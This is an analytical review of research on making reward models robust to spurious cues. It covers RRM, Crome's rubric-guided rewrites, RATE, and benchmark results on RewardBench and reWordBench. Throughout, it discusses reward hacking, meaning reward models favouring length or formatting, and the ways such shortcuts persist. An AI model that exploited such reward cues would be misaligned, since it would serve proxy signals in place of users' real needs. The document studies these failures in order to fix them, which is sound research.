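The added pairs don't penalise a reward model for preferring longer answers only when they are on-topic, but training may not produce such a model. A network that scores long answers higher in general can correct its mistakes on tie pairs, where both answers are off-topic, by reducing that preference for all answers. This may be easier than learning to switch it off for off-topic answers alone.

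Liu and colleagues' results suggest that some of the correction carries over for length. When choosing among eight answers to the same prompt, RRM selected answers about 40% shorter on average than the ordinary reward model did. But the filter could account for part of this difference. If winners in the training set are shorter on average, the model may learn a mild preference for short answers, which would offset the old bias without making the model indifferent to length. The tie pairs, which are essential in the additive case, seem to matter less in practice, since leaving them out barely changed the results of policy training.

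*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called Contrast Instructions, which uses pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. The prompts in one pair ask for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and in additive ones (red, green and blue). A reward model passes if it scores a prompt's own answer above the other prompt's answer. In a second version, the model must identify which of the two prompts a given answer belongs to.

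Reward models built on LLaMA-7B performed near chance, choosing the right answer 53.6% of the time and the right prompt 49.4% of the time. Three of the paper's authors, voting on 100 examples, scored about 82% on both tasks. The models had trained only on ordinary pairs, so their scores support RRM's premise that models learn little from such pairs about matching answers to prompts.

RRM differs mainly in how it picks the other prompts. A random partner is usually about something else entirely, so a reward model can recognise the off-topic answer from a few words. The near-twins in Contrast Instructions require a closer reading. RRM also adds ties, which Contrast Instructions does not have. Liu and colleagues contrast their method with the data augmentation in the same paper, but that technique replaces words in the answers with synonyms and swaps nothing between prompts. (*Relative Preference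 Optimization* (2024) also compares answers across related prompts, giving each comparison a weight based on how similar the prompts are, but it uses them to train a policy directly.)

Shen and colleagues trained some reward models on swapped pairs. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 64.2% at choosing the right answer and from 49.4% to 62.9% at choosing the right prompt, but only from 75.6% to 76.6% at ranking ordinary on-topic pairs. A reward model can evidently get much better at matching answers to prompts while ranking on-topic answers about as well as before, which the conditional shortcut requires. The experiment doesn't show that the models learned the shortcut, though, because a length cue agrees with many labels and losing it might not raise ranking accuracy.

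The swapped pairs seem to have helped the policy more than that one-point gain suggests. Shen and colleagues trained one policy with the ordinary reward model and another with a reward model trained on swapped pairs, then had people rate their answers to 500 Stack Exchange questions. Average usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8% with the swapped pairs, while relevance stayed at about 92% and factual accuracy hardly changed. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this was a single run and doesn't show whether the policy came to exploit other cues.

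### What would rule the shortcut out

One way to exclude the shortcut is to require a stronger property of the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a condition called counterfactual invariance. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and answer as they would have been if a spurious factor $Z$, such as length, had taken the value $z$. The reward model $r$ is invariant to $Z$ if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$$

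for all values $z$ and $z'$. This has to hold for on-topic answers as well, so the rule that adds 0.1 per word fails as soon as someone pads an egg answer. Where that asks too much of length, a narrower target is the one Fein and colleagues set, that length should not lift a wrong answer above a right one.

Either target requires on-topic pairs in which the answer with more of the cue is not the better one. A good answer and a padded copy of it could form a tie pair, or a correct short answer could beat a wrong long one. Swapping prompts cannot supply these pairs on demand. Swapped pairs can be labeled without anyone judging them because almost any random answer is off-topic, but someone has to judge whether two on-topic answers are equally good, or write them so that they are.

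To build such pairs as a test, Lu and colleagues had a language model lengthen on-topic answers and then shorten the lengthened versions, keeping the content the same. An ordinary reward model split these pairs about 75 to 25 by length, while one trained with their method split them nearly evenly. They did not test RRM this way, which would have been a fairly direct check for the shortcut. Srivastava and colleagues call RRM's kind of augmentation coarse. They use on-topic rewrites for training, with a language model changing one causal attribute of an answer at a time.

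## How does rubric-guided rewriting teach a reward model what matters?

Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), which Srivastava and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, adds on-topic answer pairs that nobody has to judge. A language model, called the oracle, edits an answer from the preference data to make it better or worse in one respect, and the direction of the edit determines which answer is labeled as preferred. Crome also adds pairs labeled as ties under unrelated prompts, much as RRM does.

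### Several attributes in place of one quality gap

RRM's causal graph compares two answers and has a single quantity, $S$, for how much better one of them serves the prompt. Crome's graph describes one answer at a time and splits its quality into parts. Arrows run from the prompt $Q$ and the answer's causal attributes $C(A)$ to the true reward $R^*$, so that

$$R^* = f^*(Q, C(A))$$

Another arrow runs from the prompt to the causal attributes, because different prompts call for different qualities in an answer. The spurious attributes $SP(A)$ have no arrow to the reward, but they correlate with the prompt and with the causal attributes, for instance because a writer's habits shape both the content and the style of an answer.

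Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the effect of causal attributes on reward is stable. If other people wrote and labelled a new set of answers, accurate answers would still be better, but spurious attributes might correlate differently with reward. In the earlier table of 100 answers, terser experts could reverse the correlation between length and quality without changing how much accuracy improves an answer.

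### Five attributes for one prompt

The oracle, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, must first identify which attributes matter for each prompt. Srivastava and colleagues give it the prompt and its two answers and ask for five mutually exclusive attributes, with importance weights that sum to 1.

The paper follows one prompt through the whole process: "Can you provide a table showing two potential causes for global warming?" The chosen answer opens with a sentence introducing its table, which explains how greenhouse gases and land use each warm the planet, and closes by noting that there are other causes. The rejected answer has a similar table with less detailed descriptions, and it ends by referring the reader to a "Table 1" that isn't there.

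For this prompt, the oracle lists accuracy (weight 0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). The weights don't appear to be used after that, since neither the rewriting instructions nor the loss includes them.

A second request is for five "causal elements" per attribute, meaning concrete things that raise or lower it. For example, explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat raises accuracy, and presenting a single cause lowers it. The request includes which answer the labeller accepted and an instruction to treat the two answers only as illustrations, but the stray reference to "Table 1" still appears twice in the resulting list. If a labeller had picked an answer for a bad reason, the oracle might well supply a better-sounding reason.

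Format and conciseness look a lot like the usual examples of spurious attributes. There is no contradiction in calling them causal here, because the user asked for a table and a table can be bloated. One element is harder to defend. The oracle counts a short opening sentence as an improvement in format, whereas Liu and colleagues give stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" as an example of an artifact. (The same list has unnecessary opening phrases lowering conciseness.)

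### Ten rewrites

The oracle then degrades the chosen answer along each attribute and upgrades the rejected answer along each attribute. Its instructions are to change the named attribute significantly, by altering the elements listed for it, and to preserve everything else. These are the results for the global-warming prompt:

| Attribute | Chosen answer, made worse | Rejected answer, made better |
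|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter, and warming has one major cause | Explains that the gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more radiation |
| Completeness | Both description cells are empty | Adds that the gases trap heat, and a note on other causes |
| Clarity | Omits how each cause leads to warming | Explains the word "albedo" and adds an example |
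| Format | Running text replaces the table | Adds an opening sentence |
| Conciseness | Adds chatty phrases and repeats itself | Drops the table's header row |

A language model then checks each rewrite against the original. It passes a rewrite only if the named attribute changed noticeably and nothing else did. (Whether such checks really isolate one attribute is doubtful: all five upgrades also drop the reference to "Table 1".)

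Nine of the ten rewrites pass. The conciseness upgrade fails, although Srivastava and colleagues use it in their main text, alongside the accuracy upgrade, to illustrate the method. They don't explain why it fails. A likely reason is that it drops the header row, which damages the table the user asked for, and keeps both descriptions word for word, which saves hardly any words.

Each rewrite that passes forms a pair with the answer it came from. The chosen answer ranks above its degraded versions, and the upgraded versions rank above the rejected answer. Crome doesn't pair an upgraded answer with the chosen one, because the edit doesn't show which of the two is better.

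For a rewrite pair with a quality gap of 1 and no difference in length, the formulas $2S$, $S + A$ and $2A$ from the discussion of Proposition 3.1 give the better answer a probability of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, respectively. $2A$, which measures only length, does worst, so such a pair can teach a reward model not to rely on length alone.

But $2S + 5A$ also gives 0.88, because $A$ is zero. A pair that holds length fixed can raise the reward model's weight on quality, but it can't lower the weight on length. Many rewrites also change the length. The accuracy upgrade is longer than the original because it explains more, so on its own this pair rewards length as well as accuracy.

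Degrading conciseness does the opposite, because the padded version is longer and loses. Training on such a pair discourages the conditional shortcut, which RRM's swapped pairs do not rule out. The number of these pairs Crome produces depends on how often the oracle lists conciseness or a similar attribute.

### The same answers under an unrelated prompt

Crome's tie pairs deal with attributes that change along with the causal one. For example, Srivastava and colleagues take a question about the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher, and two answers that differ in detail. They then attach both answers to a question about how two standards for serial data connections, RS232 and RS485, differ for a programmer. Neither answer helps the programmer, so the label is a tie, and the reward model should give no credit for the extra detail.

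RRM labels off-topic pairs by the same rule, but in Crome both answers always come from the same original prompt, and either may be a rewrite. Crome can therefore use one pair of texts twice. Under the global-warming prompt, it labels the accuracy upgrade as better than the rejected answer. Under the RS232 prompt, it labels the same two texts as a tie, so the wording that came with the extra accuracy gets no reward.

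Like RRM's ties, Crome's off-topic pairs treat true and false statements alike. But Crome also includes the on-topic versions of these pairs, in which the true statement is preferred.

Crome leaves out the other kind of pair that RRM adds, in which an on-topic answer is preferred to an off-topic one. Srivastava and colleagues consider such pairs a way to teach basic relevance, and argue that changing one attribute at a time teaches finer distinctions between relevant answers.

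### From 60,000 pairs to 210,000

Srivastava and colleagues start with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They rewrite both answers in each pair once for each of five attributes, which gives ten rewrite pairs, and they add about ten tie pairs. With the originals included, the dataset grows to about 21 times its original size, or roughly 1.26 million pairs. They put the cost of generating the 600,000 rewritten answers at about $120, compared with about $300 for training one reward model.

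The checks and a filter then cut the total to about 3.5 times the original data, or 210,000 pairs. Only around 150,000 of the 1.2 million new pairs survive, which is one in eight. (The 2025 preprint by Srivastava and colleagues gives the same final size but only one tie pair per original before filtering, which would make the surviving share closer to one in four.)

As in RRM, the filter keeps a new pair only if an ordinary reward model's probability misses the target by more than 0.2. The version of the global-warming table with empty cells is probably too easy to be kept. The padded version has a better chance, because a model that favours length would get it wrong.

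Among the tie pairs, the filter keeps those in which the ordinary model scores one of two useless answers clearly higher than the other. Relevance can't explain the difference, so the remaining pairs should be rich in whatever cues that model has learned, including ones no researcher has thought of.

### The loss and its extra minus sign

Crome's loss has one term for pairs with a winner and another for ties. Write $\Delta_{wl}$ for the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one, and $\Delta_{12}$ for the score gap between two tied answers. Both the preprint and the conference paper print the loss as

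$$-\sum_{\text{winner}} \log \sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{tie}} \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_{12}) + \log \sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big]\Big)$$

The expression in the large brackets already includes a minus sign, so it is a positive penalty. At a gap of 0, both logarithms are $\log 0.5$ and the penalty is 0.693. At a gap of 2, they are −0.127 and −2.127, and the penalty is 1.127. The penalty is therefore larger when the scores are unequal, as it should be.

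The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ turns these costs into −0.693 and −1.127. Training would then lower the loss by pushing tied answers further apart, and could go on doing so without limit. Srivastava and colleagues describe the term as encouraging a gap near zero, so they must mean a plus:

$$-\sum_{\text{winner}} \log \sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{tie}} \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_{12}) + \log \sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big]\Big)$$

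An appendix to the preprint writes the total loss as a preference loss plus $\lambda$ times a tie loss, although its definition of the tie loss repeats the stray minus sign. The experiments use $\lambda = 1$, so a tie pair counts as much as any other pair.

The loss on a tied pair never falls below 0.693, its value when the reward model gives each answer an even chance of being better. The slope of this loss at a gap of $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5$, which is 0.38 at a gap of 2 and never reaches 0.5. For a pair with a winner, the slope can approach 1 when the reward model has the order badly wrong. A single tie therefore corrects the model fairly gently compared with a pair that it has confidently put in the wrong order.

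The two terms together penalise a reward model for ignoring the prompt. Suppose the accuracy upgrade and the answer it came from are compared under the global-warming prompt, where the upgrade should win, and under the RS232 prompt, where they should tie. A model that ignores prompts must give the two texts the same reward gap under both. It minimises its total loss with a gap of 1.10, which gives the upgrade a probability of 0.75 and a total loss of 1.125. A model that uses the prompt can widen the gap under the global-warming prompt and close it under the RS232 prompt, which brings the total loss close to 0.693.

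### Why nobody has to name a spurious attribute

Srivastava and colleagues assume that an answer has a few causal attributes and a very large number of spurious ones, many of them unknown. The causal attributes are easier to list, so neither the oracle nor the reward model is ever told to ignore spurious ones such as length, bold type or flattery.

The spurious attributes fall into two groups. Some stay the same when the oracle edits an answer, so they cancel out of the score gap in a rewrite pair. The reward model learns to disregard these from the ties made from original answers, which differ in many ways. Others change with the edit, as length often does when an answer becomes more complete, and the model learns to disregard those from the ties made from rewrites.

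This makes the method depend heavily on the oracle's list. If the list omits something that matters, no rewrite will teach the reward model to value it, so only the original labels can. The irrelevant-query ties will still teach the model that it is worth nothing in an off-topic answer. If the list includes something that doesn't matter, the reward model learns to reward it. The format upgrade in the global-warming example passed its check, but it mainly teaches a preference for answers with an opening sentence.

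The preprint supports the approach with a theorem about an idealised case. Every attribute is either present or absent, and the true reward depends on the causal attributes and on pairs of them. Each rewrite flips one causal attribute and leaves the spurious ones alone. A regression then looks for the coefficients with the smallest total absolute size that reproduce the differences in true reward. With $k$ causal attributes, $\ell$ spurious ones and $m$ rewrites, the bound on the error scales with

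$$\frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}$$

The number of spurious attributes matters only through the logarithm. With $k = 5$, increasing it from 100 to 10,000 raises the second part by about 40%.

The theorem is weaker support than it looks. An attribute that is the same in an answer and its rewrite can't affect the fit by itself, and the regression gives it a weight of zero because it keeps coefficients small. A neural network isn't guaranteed to ignore such an attribute, especially if it also trains on the original biased pairs. The theorem also assumes that no spurious attributes change with the causal ones, though such attributes are a main reason for using tie pairs. With only five causal attributes, the constants in the proof make the bound larger than the error from setting every coefficient to zero. The conference paper keeps only a remark about the error and leaves formal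 guarantees to future work.

### Other ways to make a tie

Ties under unrelated prompts cannot by themselves expose the conditional shortcut, because both answers are off-topic. Srivastava and colleagues also tried two kinds of on-topic ties that could expose it.

The simpler kind, the paraphrase tie, pairs an answer with a language model's paraphrase of it under the original prompt and treats the two as tied. Srivastava and colleagues object that a paraphrase may change the content by accident, and that its changes in wording don't resemble the variation in answers a reward model has to score in use. Their own instructions may contribute to the second problem, because a paraphrase must keep the same style as well as the same meaning. A paraphrase that follows these instructions will not turn a list into a paragraph or double an answer's length.

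The other kind, which they call a causally aligned neutral, pairs the chosen answer with a rewritten answer that matches its content, and the two tie. To create the rewrite, a language model first lists how the chosen and rejected answers differ on each causal attribute, comparing content and ignoring style. It then rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. For the global-warming prompt, the rewritten answer would explain how each cause leads to warming, as the chosen answer does, but in the rejected answer's style.

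The language model can use the same technique to restore the damaged attribute in a degraded rewrite. The repaired text is then labeled a tie with the original answer. Two rounds of editing leave traces of the language model's style, such as a more formal tone, so the tie teaches the reward model not to reward or punish those traces.

Srivastava and colleagues looked at examples of content-matched ties and found the matching imperfect, so some of these pairs are labeled as ties although one answer is better. Matching the content can also change part of the style that the rewrite was supposed to keep, and the reward model then learns nothing about that part from the tie.

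They also trained one version on an equal mix of content-matched and irrelevant-query ties, and another with no ties. The standard version of Crome uses only irrelevant-query ties, which need no further rewriting and so add no new rewriting errors. It had the highest average on RewardBench, but the version whose ties were all content-matched did best on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's items in ways meant to leave the right choice unchanged.

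## Do the rewrites isolate the causes of quality?

Crome labels a rewritten answer by whether the edit was meant to improve or degrade it. That label can be right even if the edit changed several things at once, but the reward model then learns from all of those changes, including any spurious ones, such as a change in length. How well a pair isolates accuracy therefore depends on how little else the oracle changes.

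### A theorem about perfect edits

The theorem in the 2025 preprint by Srivastava and colleagues assumes that each rewrite flips one of $k$ causal attributes, chosen at random, and leaves the other causal attributes and all $\ell$ spurious ones unchanged. This requires that no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one. The theorem also assumes that attributes are either present (+1) or absent (−1), and that most of the true reward's weights on causal attributes and their products are zero.

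The regression looks for the weights with the smallest total size that reproduce the changes in true reward across $m$ rewrites. It may put weight on any attribute or on the product of any two. (The regression sees the exact size of each change in reward, whereas a Crome pair records only which answer is better.)

A small case shows why clean edits help. Let $C$ be accuracy and $S$ a polite opening, and let the true reward simply equal $C$. The learned reward is

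$$\alpha C + \beta S + \gamma CS$$

When the better answer in an original pair is accurate and polite and the worse one is neither, the score gap is $2\alpha + 2\beta$ and should equal 2. Any weights with $\alpha + \beta = 1$ satisfy this, so politeness could get all the credit. A clean rewrite changes only accuracy, $C$, which makes the gap $2\alpha + 2\gamma S$. This must equal 2 for both polite and impolite answers, so $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. The gap no longer depends on the politeness weight $\beta$, so the regression, which favors small weights, sets it to zero.

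For the general case, the theorem states that

$$\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_2 \le c\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1 \left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the list of true weights, $\hat\theta$ the learned list and $c$ a constant. $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains of $\theta$ after removing its largest weights, fewer than $k/80$ of them. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm. More attributes mean more chances that one of them will line up with the reward by coincidence, but large coincidences are exponentially rare, so the largest one grows slowly.

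If the true reward has fewer than $k/80$ nonzero weights, $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ is zero and the regression should recover the weights exactly. But with even one nonzero weight, meeting this condition takes more than 80 causal attributes, and Crome uses five.

The proof also has a gap. It arranges the changes in a table, with a row for each rewrite and a column for each feature, and requires the columns to be nearly unrelated. Each rewrite flips one of $k$ attributes, so two columns rarely have nonzero entries in the same row, and the proof bounds their average product by $4/k$. But most entries in each column are zero for the same reason, so the average square of the accuracy column is also $4/k$, not close to 1 as the proof assumes. The overlap between columns therefore doesn't shrink relative to their size as $k$ grows.

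The polite opening gives a counterexample. If every answer in the data is polite, then $S$ is always 1, and the columns $C$ and $CS$ are identical. The weights $\alpha = 1, \gamma = 0$ and $\alpha = 0, \gamma = 1$ then fit equally well and have the same total size, no matter how many rewrites and other causal attributes there are. A repaired theorem would have to assume at least that spurious attributes vary in the data.

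In the preprint, Srivastava and colleagues describe Crome as "grounded in" a causal model. In the ICLR version, they drop the theorem, change the phrase to "inspired by", and add that the causal model is conceptual and that the oracle's attributes are proxies for the true ones.

### What else changes when an answer becomes more accurate

In practice, the assumption that spurious attributes stay fixed matters most. Suppose $S$ now stands for length, and every rewrite that makes an answer more accurate also makes it longer. The gap is then $2\alpha + 2\beta$, as in the original pair. The reward model can put all the weight on accuracy, all on length, or half on each. The total size of the weights is 1 in every case, so a preference for small weights no longer selects the correct solution.

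The global-warming prompt, which asked for a table of two causes, shows how often this can happen. In the accuracy upgrade, the table's two descriptions grow from 49 words to 87. Of the nine rewrites that passed the oracle's check, eight make pairs in which the longer answer wins, and the exception is the padded answer that loses on conciseness. In the original data that Liu and colleagues used, the longer answer wins in only roughly 60% of pairs. This is only one prompt, and Crome's filter should discard many such pairs, because a reward model that favours length already gets them right. Still, the rewrites by themselves may strengthen the length cue, so removing it would depend largely on the tie pairs.

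The rewrites don't separate the causal attributes from each other either. Although the oracle's instructions require mutually exclusive attributes, the upgrades for accuracy, completeness and clarity all add a sentence explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat. A reward model can't learn from these pairs how much accuracy alone contributes to quality. This may not matter much for ranking answers, since the explanation does make the answer better.

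More seriously, the padded answer contradicts itself. The original claims that cleared land reflects less sunlight, which warms the planet, but the padding adds that without trees the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming". A reward model could therefore reject the padded answer for the contradiction without learning anything about padding or length. The oracle's check still passed the pair as a change in conciseness alone.

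Srivastava and colleagues accept that changing a causal attribute can also change spurious ones, which is a main reason they use tie pairs. They add that changing a spurious attribute can also change causal ones. They thus concede that the theorem does not describe their own rewrites.

### Rewriting the rewrite

A related problem arises in measurement. To find out how much a reward model values an attribute, one could compare the average scores of answers with and without it, but those answers will differ in other ways too. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect

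$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $X$ the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one answer that differ only in the attribute. A language model can approximate the missing version by rewriting the answer. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed that a single rewrite can give a badly biased estimate, because the language model also tidies the text.

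Their clearest demonstration tests whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Taken at face value, this means that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) rewrites the text a second time to restore the attribute, then compares the two rewrites with each other. The second rewrite of this review starts with a vowel again, has no typos and scores −5.6. The estimated effect is therefore zero, as it should be. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

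Single rewrites were less misleading in a test of whether length affects a sentiment classifier. Both single and double rewrites gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted as Reber and colleagues strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data.

They prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that those changes add to the reward separately, without changing the attribute's effect on the reward. The method may also work without these assumptions.

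Several examples from Reber and colleagues show where the second rewrite helps and where it doesn't. Each effect is the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it. The first row uses a different reward model from the others, so its scale is not comparable.

| Original text | Attribute | Original reward | After one rewrite | After two | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
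| Film review with typos | Starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Short answer on why shaking your limbs after stretching feels good | Long | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
| List of what a criminal-justice degree offers | Positive in tone | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | +0.068 | +0.070 |
| Summary of a talk about treating anxiety | Helpful | 0.164 | 0.047 | 0.040 | +0.117 | −0.007 |

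In the second row, lengthening the answer seems to help until GPT-4o shortens it again. The final version is shorter than the original and scores highest of the three, so the reward model probably liked the tidier prose. The same pattern appears in eight randomly sampled answers for which Reber and colleagues print all three rewards. The average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few for a firm estimate, but the full results point the same way, and Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from naive measurement. (Their rewrites make an answer longer in whatever way GPT-4o chooses, so a model that passes this test could still reward plain padding.)

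The third row shows an error that a second rewrite cannot remove. GPT-4o made the list negative by changing what the degree is "able to" provide into what it is "unable to" provide, which reverses the facts along with the tone. The second rewrite reverses both again, so the estimate includes the value of answering the question as well as the value of a positive tone.

In the last row, GPT-4o made the summary less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." In the second rewrite, it could not recover the lost information, so it asked the user for more details. Comparing the two rewrites then suggests that helpfulness slightly lowers the reward.

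Crome trains on single rewrites, but it is partly protected against the kind of error in the first row. The oracle's text is the preferred answer when it is an upgrade and the rejected answer when it is a degradation. If the oracle fixes typos in both, clean spelling is preferred about as often as it is rejected, provided that the filter keeps similar numbers of each. Length that comes with accuracy doesn't balance out, because the longer answer tends to be preferred in both kinds of pair. RATE can't separate length from accuracy either, because the two change together.

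### What happened in text classification

Researchers used similar edits to train text classifiers before anyone applied them to reward models. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people revise film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did poorly on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did nearly as well on each set as one trained on that set alone, and they relied less on spurious cues such as the film's genre.

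Later attempts to use such data to improve performance on unfamiliar text had mixed results. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) offers two explanations. First, a classifier trained on the edits learns to use the features that people changed, which can stop it from learning other good features that people didn't change. Second, the edits can strengthen a spurious correlation. For instance, inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, so a classifier may treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

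The first problem should affect reward models less directly. Suppose a review's plot summary and its adjectives both indicate its sentiment, and an editor reverses only the adjectives. The label flips while the plot summary stays the same, so the classifier learns to give the plot summary less weight. In a Crome rewrite pair, a feature that stays the same cancels out of the score gap, so the pair provides no evidence about its value. The tie pairs are therefore more likely than the rewrites to make the reward model undervalue a causal attribute missing from the oracle's list.

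The second problem applies fully here too. Adding an explanation is an easy way to improve an answer's accuracy, much as adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. A greater variety of edits would help in both cases. For example, an oracle could correct a false statement without adding words, or delete it.

### Who decides that conciseness matters?

Even a perfect edit wouldn't settle whether the edited attribute should count. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) sets out the idea of counterfactual invariance and describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. Causal methods can help enforce that judgement, but someone has to make it first. In Crome, the oracle makes it separately for each prompt. The ICLR abstract reflects this by describing the rubrics as causally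 relevant, or as ones the oracle "deems" to be.

Conciseness is hard to classify as causal or spurious because it partly describes length. Srivastava and colleagues list length and formatting as commonly spurious attributes in one of their ablations, although the oracle labels conciseness and format as causal for the global-warming prompt. Both classifications are defensible, but the line between causal and spurious then depends on the prompt and the oracle's judgment.

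The oracle's definitions can also conflict. For the global-warming prompt, it lists "omission of essential details or context" as increasing conciseness, but lists omitting crucial details as a fault under completeness. An edit that removed an essential detail could therefore count as an upgrade or a degradation, depending on which attribute the edit targeted. The oracle's importance weights could resolve such conflicts, but Crome appears not to use them.

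Labellers may also disagree with the oracle. One prompt in UltraFeedback asks which layer of the OSI model, a standard description of computer networks, the TCP protocol runs on. The rejected answer is a single correct sentence, and the chosen one is longer. Two oracle models listed conciseness among the five attributes that matter for this prompt. The original pair trains the reward model to prefer the longer answer here, while a conciseness rewrite would train it to prefer brevity. Perhaps the chosen answer was better for some other reason, or the labeller liked the extra detail. If users generally like the detail too, calling brevity a causal attribute imposes the oracle's preference on them.

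To see how much the choice of oracle matters, Srivastava and colleagues compared the attribute lists that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B-IT produced for 50 random prompts. Two newer language models counted the overlap and found averages of 3.72 and 3.52 shared attributes out of five. The counting was generous in places. For a prompt about simulating genetic mutations in C#, the table reports five matches, but they cover only three of Gemini's five attributes, leaving "explanation" and "analysis" unmatched. The two oracles, both from Google, could also agree with each other and still differ from the people who will use the trained model.

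People also disagree about which answers are better. In one RewardBench item, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The benchmark's preferred answer declines and recommends a lawyer. Crome, RRM and an ordinary reward model all scored the answer that drafted the notice higher, and many users would prefer it too. Srivastava and colleagues count this as a failure of all three models, though they call it a subjective boundary case.

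## How much ranking accuracy is gained, and what produces the gain?

RRM and Crome both raise a reward model's average accuracy on public ranking benchmarks, by 1 to 17 percentage points depending on the model and training data. Most of the gain comes from a few kinds of question, which hints at what the model learns from the added pairs.

### The three benchmarks

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 items with two answers each, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. In one item, a user asks to have a list of fruit sorted alphabetically, and the list includes apples and oranges twice each. The better answer keeps the repeats and the worse one drops them.

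| Category | Items | How the better answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Usually a much stronger model wrote it |
| Chat Hard | 456 | The difference is subtle; in 226 items the worse answer responds to a similar but different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | In 490 items it refuses an unsuitable request; in 250 it answers a harmless one that sounds alarming |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | It has working code or a correct maths solution |

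The RRM and Crome papers report the plain average of the four category accuracies, so a Chat Hard item counts about three times as much as a Reasoning item. By that measure, the best open model in Lambert and colleagues' paper scored 90.8%.

Leading reward models had passed 95% accuracy on RewardBench by the time Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how well such scores hold up. They altered the benchmark's items in 28 ways that should leave the right choice unchanged, such as adding typos, paraphrasing the text or putting the comment "# bad" after every line of both programs. In the original maths items, every correct solution happens to put its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Other alterations pushed some leading models below 50%. Of the seven leading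 models that score answers one at a time, the most accurate lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the original task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real users, and most items have one right answer among four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time on those. One item gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The right answer is an acute scalene triangle, and all three wrong answers describe it as obtuse. The Ties subset has prompts with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer to these prompts above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

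Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The best in Malik and colleagues' paper reached 84.1%, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. (Averages from different papers may not be comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out Ties because its judges have to pick a single best answer.)

### RRM's gain is mostly on Chat Hard

Liu and colleagues compared RRM with an ordinary reward model, both pairwise models built from Gemma-2-9b-it and trained on the 700,000-pair mixture.

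| | Ordinary | RRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 | −1.26 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 | +14.03 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 | +5.36 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 | −3.96 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 | +3.54 |

The 14-point gain on Chat Hard adds 3.5 points to the average. This accounts for the whole net improvement, because the gain on Safety and the losses on Chat and Reasoning cancel almost exactly.

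In half of the Chat Hard items, the reward model has to distinguish an answer to the given prompt from an answer to a similar prompt. RRM trains on an easier version of this task when it pairs an on-topic answer with an off-topic one, so the gain may come largely from learning to match answers to prompts. Relying less on length and polish could also help, because many of the worse answers in this category look good on the surface. The benchmark can't separate the two effects.

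On Reasoning, RRM's error rate rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and code, which would explain why RRM doesn't improve accuracy there, but not why it reduces it. One possible reason is that every correct maths answer is boxed. If the ordinary model had learned to give boxed answers higher rewards, some of its accuracy on these items would come from their format, and training that weakened this preference would lower its accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested this on RRM's own models.

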